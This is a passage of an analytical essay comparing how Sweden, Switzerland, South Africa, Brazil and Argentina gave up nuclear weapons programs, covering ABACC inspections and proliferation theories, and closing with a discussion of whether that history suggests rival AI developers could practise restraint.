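Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement covers the problem by allowing Brazil to use safeguarded material for submarines and prototype reactors if it agrees on special procedures with the IAEA. These procedures could, for example, let inspectors measure the fuel before it goes into the submarine and again when it comes out. In between, they would need some other evidence that the fuel was still on board.

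Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks, according to the IAEA's 2024 report on the program. It made an initial proposal in 2022, described in a working paper published by the United Nations. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025), Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna welcomed the continuing work between Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA. Australia has a stake in the outcome because it is also negotiating over submarines.

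The talks were continuing in May 2026. Brazil told the review conference that senior ABACC and IAEA officials had visited the relevant plants. It said the procedures would protect sensitive information while letting the IAEA give assurance that no material had been diverted. The late delivery date leaves time to negotiate, though a land-based prototype could need the arrangement sooner.

Rauf, a safeguards specialist, objects to exempting naval fuel from full safeguards at all, because he thinks it creates a two-tier system. Brazil replies that the NPT does not forbid naval reactors and that the safeguards rules explicitly provide for them. Brazil is right on both points, but Rauf is worried about the precedent, since a less trustworthy government can later ask for whatever Brazil and Australia obtain.

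The submarine also complicates relations between Brazil and Argentina. Argentina has no nuclear submarine, and a British one sank its *General Belgrano*. ABACC can help show that Brazil is not turning the fuel into bombs, but the submarine will give Brazil a considerable military advantage even if Brazil keeps all its promises.

### Criticisms of ABACC

ABACC draws its inspectors from the nuclear sectors it inspects. Sending them to the other country's plants only partly resolves this conflict of interest, because Argentine and Brazilian nuclear engineers share a long resentment of foreign restrictions and may agree too easily on what counts as an unreasonable demand. Joint inspections with the IAEA answer this criticism better, since at Resende it was the IAEA that pressed for more access.

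The Resende dispute also showed the limits of ABACC. Its founders had hoped it would reduce friction with the IAEA, yet Brazil and the IAEA quarreled publicly for months.

Marzo complains that the IAEA and ABACC duplicate each other's work, while Brazil argues that their inspections reinforce each other. Kassenova suggests that the IAEA may eventually hand over more work to ABACC because its workload is growing and its budget is flat.

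The most serious criticism is that ABACC has little power to look for undeclared sites. The IAEA regularly concludes that none of Brazil's *declared* material has gone to weapons. Since 2010, it has been able to draw a broader conclusion about South Africa, which has an Additional Protocol.

Brazil's answer is that secrets do not last in a democracy. This has some merit, since journalists exposed the Cachimbo shafts without help from inspectors. But a free press can also publish accusations that nobody can settle. In 2005 a former head of Brazil's nuclear agency claimed that the armed forces had continued working on a bomb after Collor ended the program, and had obtained enriched uranium for it. Squassoni and Fite report that the government vehemently denied this. Inspectors with wider access would have had a better chance of showing who was right.

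Kassenova proposes giving ABACC the authority to check for undeclared material. In *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*, Luers describes a similar idea among nonproliferation experts, who think it would also reduce the burden on the IAEA. The change would suit both countries, which dislike outside interference, and Argentine inspectors who know the region might notice things that IAEA inspectors would miss. But it would not address the old fear that the two governments might cheat together.

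### Could other rivals copy it?

No other pair of countries has created an agency like ABACC in 35 years, though 114 countries belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones, which require much less of them. In December 2014 Dunlap asked ABACC's two directors of planning and evaluation whether the model could spread. Orpet Peixoto, from Brazil, thought parts of it could work even in the Middle East. Sonia Fernández Moreno, from Argentina, was more doubtful, because in South America engineers had learned to trust each other before their leaders did.

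Their disagreement was narrower than it sounds. Peixoto admitted that the model would be hard to use between countries that had less confidence in each other or unequal nuclear status. He pointed out that technical groups had spent years making the two countries' accounting systems compatible before the presidents could create an agency. Both directors thought the model had required compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspections.

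After the leaders of North and South Korea met in April 2018, Kutchesfahani (2018) recommended the South American example to them in *Nuclear Diplomacy Between Brazil and Argentina*. She suggested regular meetings between leaders and experts, followed by South Korean and IAEA visits to North Korean nuclear sites. She conceded that South America had no parallel to North Korea's nuclear weapons or South Korea's place under the American nuclear umbrella. Because North Korea would have to dismantle an arsenal, while Brazil and Argentina only had to show that they were not building bombs, the South African inspections are a closer guide to the technical work. ABACC has had a cooperation agreement with a South Korean safeguards institute since 2006, but North Korea is not part of it.

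In the Middle East, Israel has nuclear weapons and its rivals do not. Israel would reject a mutual inspection agency that covered its weapons plants, and its neighbors would reject one that left them out. Governments there also have to consider what a hostile neighbor might do with a detailed description of their plants. Brazil warned the 2026 conference that verification would suffer badly if states began to treat inspected plants as legitimate targets.

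Dunlap wonders whether India and Pakistan might be better candidates because both have nuclear weapons. That would remove the inequality, but it would leave the inspectors without a clear purpose. ABACC works because it accounts for all nuclear material in both countries, so any gap is suspicious. Indian and Pakistani inspectors could account for all the material at a civilian power station without learning anything about the uranium and plutonium going into weapons elsewhere. A narrower agreement, such as one to stop producing new weapons material at certain plants, would give them something to check.

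ABACC's individual techniques are easier to copy elsewhere than the institution itself. Luers mentions the ABACC-Cristallini sampling method, which other inspectorates could use without any political change, and thinks ABACC's experience with remote monitoring could help verify disarmament.

Even Brazil and Argentina have trouble repeating their success in other fields. *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, a paper from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, proposes cooperating on lithium and niobium. It takes ABACC as its precedent but warns that the conditions are different. Both countries wanted to avoid a nuclear arms race, whereas in minerals they compete for investment and profits. A joint ocean-monitoring satellite is years late and now due in 2027. The paper also credits ABACC's durability to its insulation from the foreign ministries. That seems wrong, or at least too strong,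 since those ministries supply half the members of its commission. The common interest in avoiding an arms race is a more convincing explanation.

### Did inspection create trust or require it?

Fernández Moreno's argument implies that rivals must trust each other before they can inspect each other. The order of events mostly supports this. The dam settlement, the 1980 cooperation agreement and the presidents' visits to the secret plants all came before ABACC, and every earlier proposal for mutual inspection had failed.

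Lack of trust contributed to those failures, but Brazil was also behind in enrichment at the time, and Sarney was too weak to overrule his armed forces. Rough equality between rivals, and leaders who control their own programs, may therefore matter as much as goodwill.

The presidential visits also make it harder to separate trust from inspection. Each side took a limited risk, watched how the other responded and then took a larger one, although the presidents measured nothing. The governments had already shown each other their most sensitive plants by the time inspectors arrived to take measurements.

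Inspections then built a kind of confidence that friendship between the presidents could not. Dunlap credits ABACC with building the trust that Brazil and Argentina needed to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force and join the NPT. Outsiders with no particular reason to trust either government could also look at the results.

South Africa is a partial exception to Fernández Moreno's rule. Few governments trusted it in 1991, but inspections persuaded most of them within a few years. However, the inspectors came from an international agency, and the South African government had already destroyed its weapons and had strong reasons to cooperate. Two rivals inspecting each other while their plants are still running would have none of those advantages.

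Running ABACC has taken less goodwill than creating it did. Alfonsín and Sarney had to get along well enough to open their plants. ABACC has kept working since Javier Milei became president of Argentina in December 2023, even though relations with Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, are so poor that Argentina's ambassador returned home in August 2026, as NoticiasNet reported.

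## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the five states, only Brazil and Argentina restrained each other. Sweden, Switzerland and South Africa each stopped alone, and no rival gave up a weapon in return.

| | Sweden | Switzerland | South Africa | Brazil | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat when it stopped | High: Soviet Union nearby | Moderate: Soviet Union farther off | Falling: Angola accord signed | Low | Low from Brazil |
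| Outside protection | American help likely, never promised | None | Doubtful | No role in the decision | No role in the decision |
| Pressure from suppliers | Cheap American fuel, with conditions | Uranium hard to buy | Fuel cut off from 1975, then sanctions | Fuel guarantee withdrawn in 1974 | Export limits from 1978 |
| Domestic opposition | Strong and public | Large minority, lost two votes | None in public: secret program | Civilian presidents against part of the military | Civilian president from 1983 |
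| Change of regime | None | None | New president, majority rule ahead | Civilian rule in 1985 | Civilian rule in 1983 |
| Cost of weapons program | Planned: 1.1–2 billion kronor | Planned: 0.7–2.1 billion francs | Actual: under 680 million rand | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |
| Stage reached | Latency | Study | Six weapons | Latency | Latency |
| What the rival gave | Nothing | Nothing | Cuban troops left Angola, no nuclear concession | The same limits | The same limits |

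No row in the table has the same entry for every state. The closest thing to a common factor, which the table leaves out, is that each state's armed forces were no longer united in pressing for the bomb by the time the state stopped its program. The Swedish services quarrelled over money, and the Swiss military had lost the government's trust. South Africa's forces did not object to disarming. Brazil's navy argued against building weapons, and Argentina's officers had lost a war and then control of the government.

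That cannot be the whole explanation, because India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 without consulting its armed services. But it may help explain why stopping did the five governments so little political damage.

### Threats and protectors

Most policymakers and scholars have held that states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet in another way, and otherwise do not. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, calls this the security model. It describes the spread of nuclear weapons as a chain reaction, in which the Soviet Union built the bomb in response to the United States, India in response to China, and Pakistan in response to India.

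South Africa's decision to disarm fits this model well, but its decision to build fits less well. Sagan points out that its engineers tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974, more than a year before Cuban troops intervened in Angola.

Switzerland is the hardest of the five cases for the security model to explain. It feared the Soviet Union, had no nuclear protector, and stopped anyway. Defenders of the model could reply that the Soviet army would have been fighting NATO at the same time, and that the NPT removed the danger of a West German bomb. Those are fair points, but they show how easily the model can be adjusted to fit a case after the fact. Sagan complains that scholars too often see a state hold back and then look for whatever must have made it feel safer.

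Sagan also compares France with its neighbors. West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Switzerland, Belgium, Norway and Sweden were all capable of building nuclear weapons, and most faced a Soviet threat at least as great as France did, but only France built them. France started secret weapons research in December 1954 and found money for a prototype the following May. Both steps came before the usual explanation for its decision, the Suez crisis of 1956, when Soviet threats and American economic pressure forced France to withdraw from Egypt.

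*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* defends the older view. It accepts that domestic politics and norms matter, but argues that security concerns lie behind both. Erlander's fear that a bomb would make Sweden a target is one example. But on this account, a concern for security can lead a state either to build the bomb or to refuse it, so the threat alone no longer predicts which it will do.

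Protection by a nuclear power is an equally unreliable predictor of whether a state will forgo nuclear weapons. Solingen (1994) argues in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* that such protection was neither necessary nor sufficient. It played no part when Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa changed course, and it did not persuade Pakistan or Israel to stop. Miller (2016) reports in *Article Review 50* that 12 of 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons.

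### Politics at home, prestige and trade

One of Sagan's two alternatives to the security model is the domestic politics model, in which scientists who want interesting work and large budgets find allies among officers and politicians, and the coalition looks for a threat to justify the program. A reversal should therefore follow an upheaval at home more often than a change abroad. In South Africa, de Klerk asked for a plan to dismantle the bombs as soon as he took office in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. In Argentina, defeat by a nuclear-armed Britain in 1982 should have made a bomb more attractive, yet the next government moved toward restraint.

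Sweden had no such upheaval. The same party and prime minister governed from the early studies until the country signed the NPT. Its pro-bomb coalition broke up, which fits a looser version of the model, but Sagan admits that nobody has a developed theory of when such coalitions form or win.

In the norms model, nuclear weapons are symbols, like a national airline that a poor country runs at a loss because modern states have one. De Gaulle wanted a French bomb largely so that France would remain a great power in its own eyes and in others'. Sagan argues that the NPT changed what earned prestige, so that by the 1990s a new nuclear power was grouped with Iraq and North Korea rather than with the great powers, as it had been in the 1960s.

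South Africa's wish to end its isolation fits an explanation based on norms, but the cases of Brazil and Argentina don't, at least if the norm is the NPT itself. Both countries considered the treaty discriminatory and gave up their nuclear option years before they joined. Sweden and Switzerland had also largely stopped before they signed, so the treaty itself could not have caused them to stop, though the debate that led to it may have influenced them.

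Solingen looks at who gains from trade. Exporters, large banks and finance ministries want foreign loans, markets and technology, and from the 1970s a suspicious nuclear program put all of these at risk. Protected industries, state enterprises and nationalist politicians had less to lose. She predicts that governments that rely on the first group will accept nuclear limits more readily, though she calls the relationship probabilistic. She finds that, apart from the original five nuclear powers, no state that had considered a nuclear option in the previous three decades had endorsed a nuclear-weapon-free zone under a nationalist coalition.

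Menem and Collor are her best examples. Both opened their economies and accepted mutual inspection within about two years of taking office. Menem even put the nuclear program under a planning official whose main goal was to privatize it.

Earlier events in Argentina count against Solingen's argument. The secret enrichment project began in 1978, when José Martínez de Hoz, a champion of open markets, was running the economy. Solingen replies that liberal reformers were too weak to overcome the navy, which protected the program. That is plausible, but it means liberal economic policy was not enough. Brazil's Sarney poses the opposite problem. In 1987 he suspended payments on Brazil's foreign debt, yet in the same year he toured Argentina's secret enrichment plant. Solingen describes nuclear cooperation in this period as moderate and without a real breakthrough. That understates the importance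 of the visits, which opened plants that both military governments had hidden.

She has a stronger case against the idea that democracy produces restraint, since generals began the South American cooperation while elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree to disarm.

### Leaders, allies and suppliers

The political scientist Jacques Hymans puts more weight on how leaders see their nation. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he argues that leaders are most likely to seek the bomb when they fear a foreign enemy and also believe their country is at least the enemy's equal. Most leaders lack that combination, which would explain why so few states have nuclear weapons.

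Hymans's earlier work on Argentina supports this. Monteiro and Debs quote his finding that its program "was not aimed at building nuclear weapons". In 1973 Argentina bought its second power reactor from Canada and turned down a German offer that included the latest centrifuge technology. A government that wanted a bomb would have been unlikely to make that choice. Hymans also reports that American officials in the late 1960s were puzzled to find that neither Brazil nor Argentina expected the other to build a bomb.

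Erlander fits Hymans's theory poorly. He favored a Swedish bomb at first and later opposed it, and it is hard to believe that his whole idea of Sweden changed in between, though his party, his budget and his view of the risks did change. De Klerk and Botha fit the theory better, since de Klerk dismantled the weapons that Botha had continued to build, but de Klerk also took office at a safer time.

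Other scholars emphasize pressure from abroad. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) examines West Germany's interest in the bomb between 1954 and 1969. Gerzhoy argues that a client state in danger will want its own weapons as well as an ally's protection, because it can never fully rely on the ally's promise. To prevent the client from building them, the protector must threaten to abandon it if it does and promise to keep protecting it if it does not. The threat works best on a client that depends heavily on its protector.

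West Germany had hundreds of thousands of American troops, a formal security guarantee and American nuclear weapons on its soil, and it still considered building a bomb. Miller thinks Gerzhoy proves that American coercion made West Germany back down, but asks how much reassurance has to accompany the threat. When President Johnson dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, West German interest in a bomb revived.

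Even there, the final step depended on an election. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, opposed the NPT because he feared it would limit Germany's options (Payne, 2026, *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*). West Germany signed only after Willy Brandt became chancellor in the autumn of 1969.

Gerzhoy's argument applies only loosely to the five cases. The United States had some leverage over Sweden through fuel and missiles, but it had no troops there to threaten to withdraw, and Switzerland had no protector to lose.

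Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programs but have not halted programs already under way. South Africa fits the second part of this finding, since it kept building weapons throughout the 1980s.

Argentina is a problem for Miller's finding. The American export law of 1978 was meant to discourage sensitive nuclear work, but Argentina responded within months by secretly starting to enrich uranium. Brazil did the same in 1979. If these were weapons programs, the threat of sanctions helped to start them. If Monteiro and Debs are right that both countries wanted independence rather than a bomb, Miller's finding still holds, but the law pushed both closer to being able to build one.

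*Theory of Nuclear Reversal* argues that a state is more likely to give up a nuclear program when other states use both rewards and penalties, backed by the possibility of military force. None of the five cases fits this account well. Sweden received missiles and cheap fuel, but nobody threatened to bomb its reactors. In South Africa, de Klerk decided to disarm without first negotiating anything in return.

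American pressure may also be weakening. *The End of Inhibition?* (2023) argues that political polarization at home and a less favorable balance of power are undermining the American policies that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Levite gives the United States most of the credit for the climate in which states chose to hold back. If both are right, the conditions that helped restrain Sweden are less common now.

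Vipin Narang's idea of hedging describes four of the five cases better than any other theory. Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil and Argentina kept open the option of building nuclear weapons for decades but never built any. Hedging describes what a state does while it waits, but it doesn't explain why the state stops waiting. South Africa, the fifth case, went well beyond hedging and built weapons, yet still gave them up.

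### Thirty-one countries, or thirty-one episodes

These theories lean heavily on a few well-known cases. Larger comparisons need a list of nuclear weapons programs, and the lists differ. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa makes ten that have ever acquired them. Beyond that, the number 31 turns up three times with three meanings:

- Fuhrmann and Tkach count 31 countries that were *able* to build nuclear weapons at some point.
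- Bleek counts about 31 whose governments *explored* the idea.
- Monteiro and Debs list 31 *episodes* in 27 countries, because Australia, Iran, Taiwan and Yugoslavia each tried twice.

The middle category, pursuit, is the least certain. The Belfer Center's summary of Bleek's paper gives the number of countries that launched weapons programs as 17, while a repost of the summary gives 16.

Borderline cases explain much of the variation between lists. Indonesia announced in the mid-1960s that it would acquire nuclear weapons but does not seem to have considered investing in the technology, so some lists include it and Monteiro and Debs leave it out. They add Argentina to the list they borrowed from Sagan. They date Brazil's program from 1953, when it tried to buy three German centrifuges, and Argentina's from 1968, when it began separating plutonium on a small scale, but they conclude that neither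 country was seeking a bomb. A researcher who required evidence of a decision to build weapons would exclude both countries.

The five states in this comparison are also a biased sample, because all of them gave up. Someone who studied only India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would conclude that states don't give up their programs. Monteiro and Debs cover both successes and failures, and the following table sorts their 31 episodes by outcome. It leaves out Iran's second program and Syria's, which they treat as unfinished. South Africa counts as a state that got the bomb.

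| Situation | Got the bomb | Stopped without it |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary and a nuclear-armed ally | 8 | 10 |
| An adversary and no nuclear-armed ally | 2 | 6 |
| No clear adversary | 0 | 3 |

Even among states that faced an adversary, more programs stopped than produced a weapon. States with a nuclear-armed ally were no more likely to stop. Of their 18 programs, 8 produced a weapon, compared with 2 of 8 in states without such an ally. Those two were the American and Soviet programs. The difference does not prove that allies encourage states to build nuclear weapons, because a state in danger tends to seek both allies and weapons.

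In 12 of the 19 episodes that ended without a weapon, at least one adversary already had the bomb, so restraint despite a nuclear-armed rival is fairly common. But most of these states were far weaker than their rival. Monteiro and Debs measure this with a standard index of national power. Every state that got the bomb had at least 13 percent of its adversaries' power. In 11 of the 16 episodes in which a state with an adversary stopped, the state had less than that.

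Sweden had about 2 percent of the Soviet Union's power and Switzerland 1 percent. States that weak may give up because a stronger enemy could destroy the program before it produced anything, or because a few bombs would not change the balance much. The list cannot show which reason mattered. It also leaves out most countries, which never started a program, so it does little to explain why most governments are not tempted.

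### Why latent states both start and stop

Many earlier researchers had treated progress toward the bomb as irreversible. Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, allow for states turning back and study starting and stopping together. They use a multistate model, a statistical method that estimates how likely a country is to move from one condition to another, in this case by starting a program, acquiring a weapon or reversing course.

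Researchers have found that nuclear latency, meaning the skills and plants needed to build a weapon, makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons, but also more likely to give up its program. They argue that a latent state loses less by stopping because it can restart more easily. A state that could resume in two years can take a risk on its neighbors that would be too great for one that needs fifteen.

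A higher chance of stopping does not make latency safe. Suppose that a state without it has a 1 percent chance each year of starting a program and, once it has one, a 4 percent chance of stopping. For a latent state, suppose the figures are 4 and 10 percent. Leaving aside states that finish a weapon, the long-run share of years with a program is:

*chance of starting ÷ (chance of starting + chance of stopping)*

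So in this imaginary example, the first state has a program 20 percent of the time and the latent state 29 percent, even though the latent state gives up programs more readily.

Taiwan shows that a state that can easily restart its program may do so. It stopped in 1977 under American pressure and tried again ten years later, after the United States had ended their defense treaty. None of the five states here has restarted. Brazil fits the explanation best, since Collor ended the secret program but kept the ability to enrich uranium. Sweden fits less well because it closed its plutonium laboratory and poured away its heavy water, which a government that wanted an easy way to restart would hardly have done.

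Ordinary nuclear power seems to matter less than latency. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that states with energy programs have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons. This is compatible with latency mattering, because a country can run power stations for decades on imported fuel without owning an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

Mattiacci and Jones also find that the international nonproliferation regime, the system of treaties and controls built around the NPT, discourages states from starting programs but makes existing ones less likely to end. Miller found the same pattern with sanctions. This is probably a selection effect, in which the treaty deters less committed governments and those that start anyway are the most determined.

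Examining only states with programs makes pressure look weaker than it is. It shows sanctions failing repeatedly but leaves out the governments that never began a program because they expected sanctions. Miller's later book allows for these missing cases, according to the introduction to a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars. A test of modern sanctions would also leave out Sweden's program, because it ended before the United States began to apply sanctions regularly.

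### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are the natural comparison with Brazil and Argentina. All four stayed outside the NPT in its early decades, and India, like Brazil and Argentina, claimed a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. But India and Pakistan both built nuclear weapons and tested them in May 1998.

India and Pakistan did not give up their nuclear weapons programs as Brazil and Argentina did, and the simplest reason is that they were much more serious enemies. In 1971 India defeated Pakistan in a war that split Pakistan in two, and Pakistan began its weapons program the following year. Pakistan had weaker conventional forces, so a bomb offered it protection that no promise from India could. Brazil and Argentina, by contrast, had not fought each other since 1828.

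India had a second rival, China. The two had fought a war in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. Any limit India accepted together with Pakistan would have left India facing a nuclear-armed China. Brazil and Argentina could agree on limits between themselves because neither had another nuclear rival in the region.

Even here, security is only part of the explanation. India held its first nuclear test ten years after China's, although American intelligence had thought it could do so in four or five. Sagan describes a long quarrel during those years. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought a bomb was too expensive. Homi Bhabha, head of the atomic energy commission, said 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, but that figure left out the reactors and the plants to separate plutonium. Shastri allowed some preparatory work, but Bhabha's successor stopped it.

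Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 explosion on the advice of a small circle. The defense minister learned of the final decision about ten days before the test, and the foreign minister learned 48 hours before. Gandhi was deeply unpopular at the time, and public support for her rose by a third in the following month. Sagan concedes that this does not prove she acted for domestic reasons. But it suggests that a different prime minister could have waited longer, as Erlander did.

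### What happened to Ukraine and Libya

Giving up nuclear weapons looks less attractive if the states that did so were later attacked. None of the five has been attacked by the rival it feared, but Ukraine and Libya were both attacked later.

Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, though it never had operational control of them. It had declared in 1990 that it would not keep nuclear weapons, mainly to strengthen its claim to independence from Moscow. Public support for keeping them grew from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993. The government gave them up anyway, in return for American money and written assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. The last weapons left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

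In 1996, Sagan used Ukraine to show the strength of the NPT norm, noting that some prominent scholars had called nuclear weapons the only rational answer to the Russian threat. Their warning about Russia has held up better than the security assurances Ukraine received, but it is unclear whether the weapons would have helped. Ukraine would have had to take control of them, maintain them and endure sanctions while its economy was collapsing and neighboring Russia had every reason to stop it.

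Libya, which had a nuclear weapons program but no bomb, agreed in December 2003 to dismantle the program in exchange for better relations with the United States and Britain. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the West had tricked Libya into disarming, and defended North Korea's own weapons on those grounds. Libya's fate gave the North Korean government a strong argument against ending its program, but did not cause the program, since North Korea had tested its first device in 2006.

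Both cases weaken the idea that a state can safely trade a weapon for a promise. They provide less evidence about mutual restraint, because Russia and the NATO powers kept their own arsenals throughout, and neither Ukraine nor Libya had inspectors in, or any other leverage over, the states that later attacked them.

### Were they rivals, and would the bomb have decided anything?

These five states would set a more impressive example if each had faced a dangerous rival and given up a weapon that could have settled the contest, but few came close to doing both.

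Sweden and Switzerland had the most dangerous opponent, the Soviet Union, but they were not in a race with it. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and had no need to hurry in response to either country. The 100 battlefield weapons that Swedish officers wanted might have greatly increased an invader's losses, but they would not have let Sweden win a nuclear war.

South Africa's relative power depends on which states are counted as its adversaries. Monteiro and Debs list only Angola, and on their index South Africa was seven times as powerful, the highest ratio for any state they compare. If they had included the Soviet Union, the ratio would have been close to zero. South Africa's six bombs were of little use in Angola, and using them against the Soviet Union would have been nearly suicidal.

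Brazil and Argentina were much better matched, and each could have gained a lead over the other. But their main dispute was over water, and Monteiro and Debs doubt that a nuclear weapon would have helped in bargaining over a dam. Building a bomb first would have alarmed the other country, encouraged it to build one too, and brought little benefit.

The Second World War came much closer to a true race. According to Sagan, none of the main powers was certain that a bomb was possible, but each knew that others could be working on one. The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all started programs.

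## Whether nuclear restraint shows that AI rivals could hold back

The wartime race for the bomb is an obvious precedent for people who think nobody can slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

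The nuclear cases suggest a reply:

1. Many people hold that competition makes restraint on AI impossible.
2. States with dangerous rivals have nevertheless given up powerful technologies that they could have built.
3. So competition alone does not settle whether AI developers can hold back.

Sweden was within a few years of building a nuclear bomb when it stopped, even though the nearby Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and Sweden got nothing in return. Its example shows only that competition doesn't always prevent restraint. Something else, such as profit, might still rule out restraint on AI.

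The nuclear cases do not show that the United States and China are likely to hold back on AI. The two powers that led the nuclear competition both built the bomb, and most of the states that stopped were far weaker than their rivals. More than half of the programs that Monteiro and Debs list ended without a weapon, but that figure is no guide to what the world's two strongest countries will do.

### The technologies Grace lists

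Grace made a general version of this argument in 2022 for the research group AI Impacts, and it depends very little on nuclear weapons. She lists technologies that she guesses are valuable, but whose development or use has been far slower than it could have been because people worried about safety or ethics:

- medical research, such as human trials of strep A vaccines, which US regulators banned from the 1970s to the 2000s
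- nuclear energy
- fracking
- genetic technologies, including modified foods, gene drives and early recombinant DNA research
- nuclear, biological and "maybe chemical" weapons
- human cloning and the genetic modification of humans
- new recreational drugs
- geoengineering
- much of the scientific research on people

Grace concedes of the weapons that "maybe these just aren't useful". This matters because giving up something useless takes no restraint, and a bomb would have done little for several of the five states. Human genetic modification is a better example for her argument. She thinks it would make countries more competitive, yet they barely pursue it, and they never had to negotiate an agreement. A scientist who edited the genes of babies in China went to prison.

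Most items on the list are technologies that moved slowly, rather than ones that countries gave up. Many countries run nuclear reactors, for example. Grace claims that deliberate slowing is common and that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

The five nuclear cases also fit her heading imperfectly. Swedish campaigners objected to the bomb on moral grounds, but the armed services' quarrel over money mattered too, and de Klerk wanted to end South Africa's isolation. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a rival might hold back for its own reasons even if it doesn't share others' fears about safety.

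### When holding back is the selfish choice

Grace also doubts that AI is an arms race. In her model of an arms race, building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In her "suicide race", if either player builds, both are destroyed and lose ten units each. In her third game, the chance of destruction is 50 percent. The table shows one player's average result.

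| The other player | This player | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds back | Builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Builds | Holds back | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Building benefits a player in the arms race, whatever the other player does, but never in the suicide race. When the chance of destruction is 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other.

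With these numbers, players should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and never build if it is above 90. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. If destruction meant losing 100 units instead of ten, then once the risk passed about 8 percent, a player whose rival held back would do best to hold back too. The 90 percent threshold would not change, because in her game a second builder adds nothing to the danger.

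Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, illustrates the point in a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if one country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which could easily outweigh the benefit of winning.

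Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will go after a hare if he expects the other to leave. A government that is sure its rival will race can therefore help cause a race. The comparison fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, that government may race whatever others do.

The nuclear cases only partly test this reasoning. A Swedish bomb would have endangered Sweden because of how the Soviet Union might respond, whereas the fear about AI is that its own developers could lose control of it. Brazil and Argentina came closest to a stag hunt, because each could do without a bomb as long as the other did, but would have had a reason to build one if the other had.

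### What restraint would cost

Carlsmith favors "capability restraint", limiting AI development so that safety research has time to keep up. One drawback he considers is that delay would postpone AI's benefits. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a further 0.1 percent annual risk of some other catastrophe ending civilization's prospects. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that reduction would be easy to achieve for at least a few years of delay, though perhaps not for decades.

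He worries more that an authority able to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere could abuse its power, especially if it also controlled the most advanced systems. He also worries that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states that kept developing AI or used the pause to catch up.

Restraint in AI could also become less effective over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused, one with a tenth as much compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The amount of highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb does not fall at anything like that rate, so limits that Brazil and Argentina accepted in 1991 still made sense ten years later.

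Carlsmith expects that a large group of countries could maintain restraint for a few years by controlling compute, but he doubts they could do so for decades. He supports serious work on restraint but rejects the view that people worried about AI should work only on that.

### Followers, leaders and protectors

None of the five states was ahead in the nuclear competition. A state that is behind gives up less by stopping than the leader would, because the weapon already exists and the state can't prevent anyone from having it. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had more to lose by stopping, raced each other.

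The United States and the Soviet Union did accept some limits. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that their negotiations produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of it, they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. This is evidence that leading rivals can limit how they compete after a bad scare, but not that they will forgo the weapon, since both kept building more.

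The followers' example is still useful because an agreement between the United States and China to hold back would work only if other capable countries stayed out of the race. Most countries that could build a nuclear bomb never did, though latecomers would be harder to keep out of AI because the compute it requires is falling.

Some of the five also had protection or expected it. Swedish officers believed that the United States would help them, whereas neither of today's leading AI powers, the United States and China, can turn to a protector against the other. But Switzerland stopped without a protector, and the United States and China each have a large nuclear arsenal that they intend to keep, which none of the five states had when it stopped.

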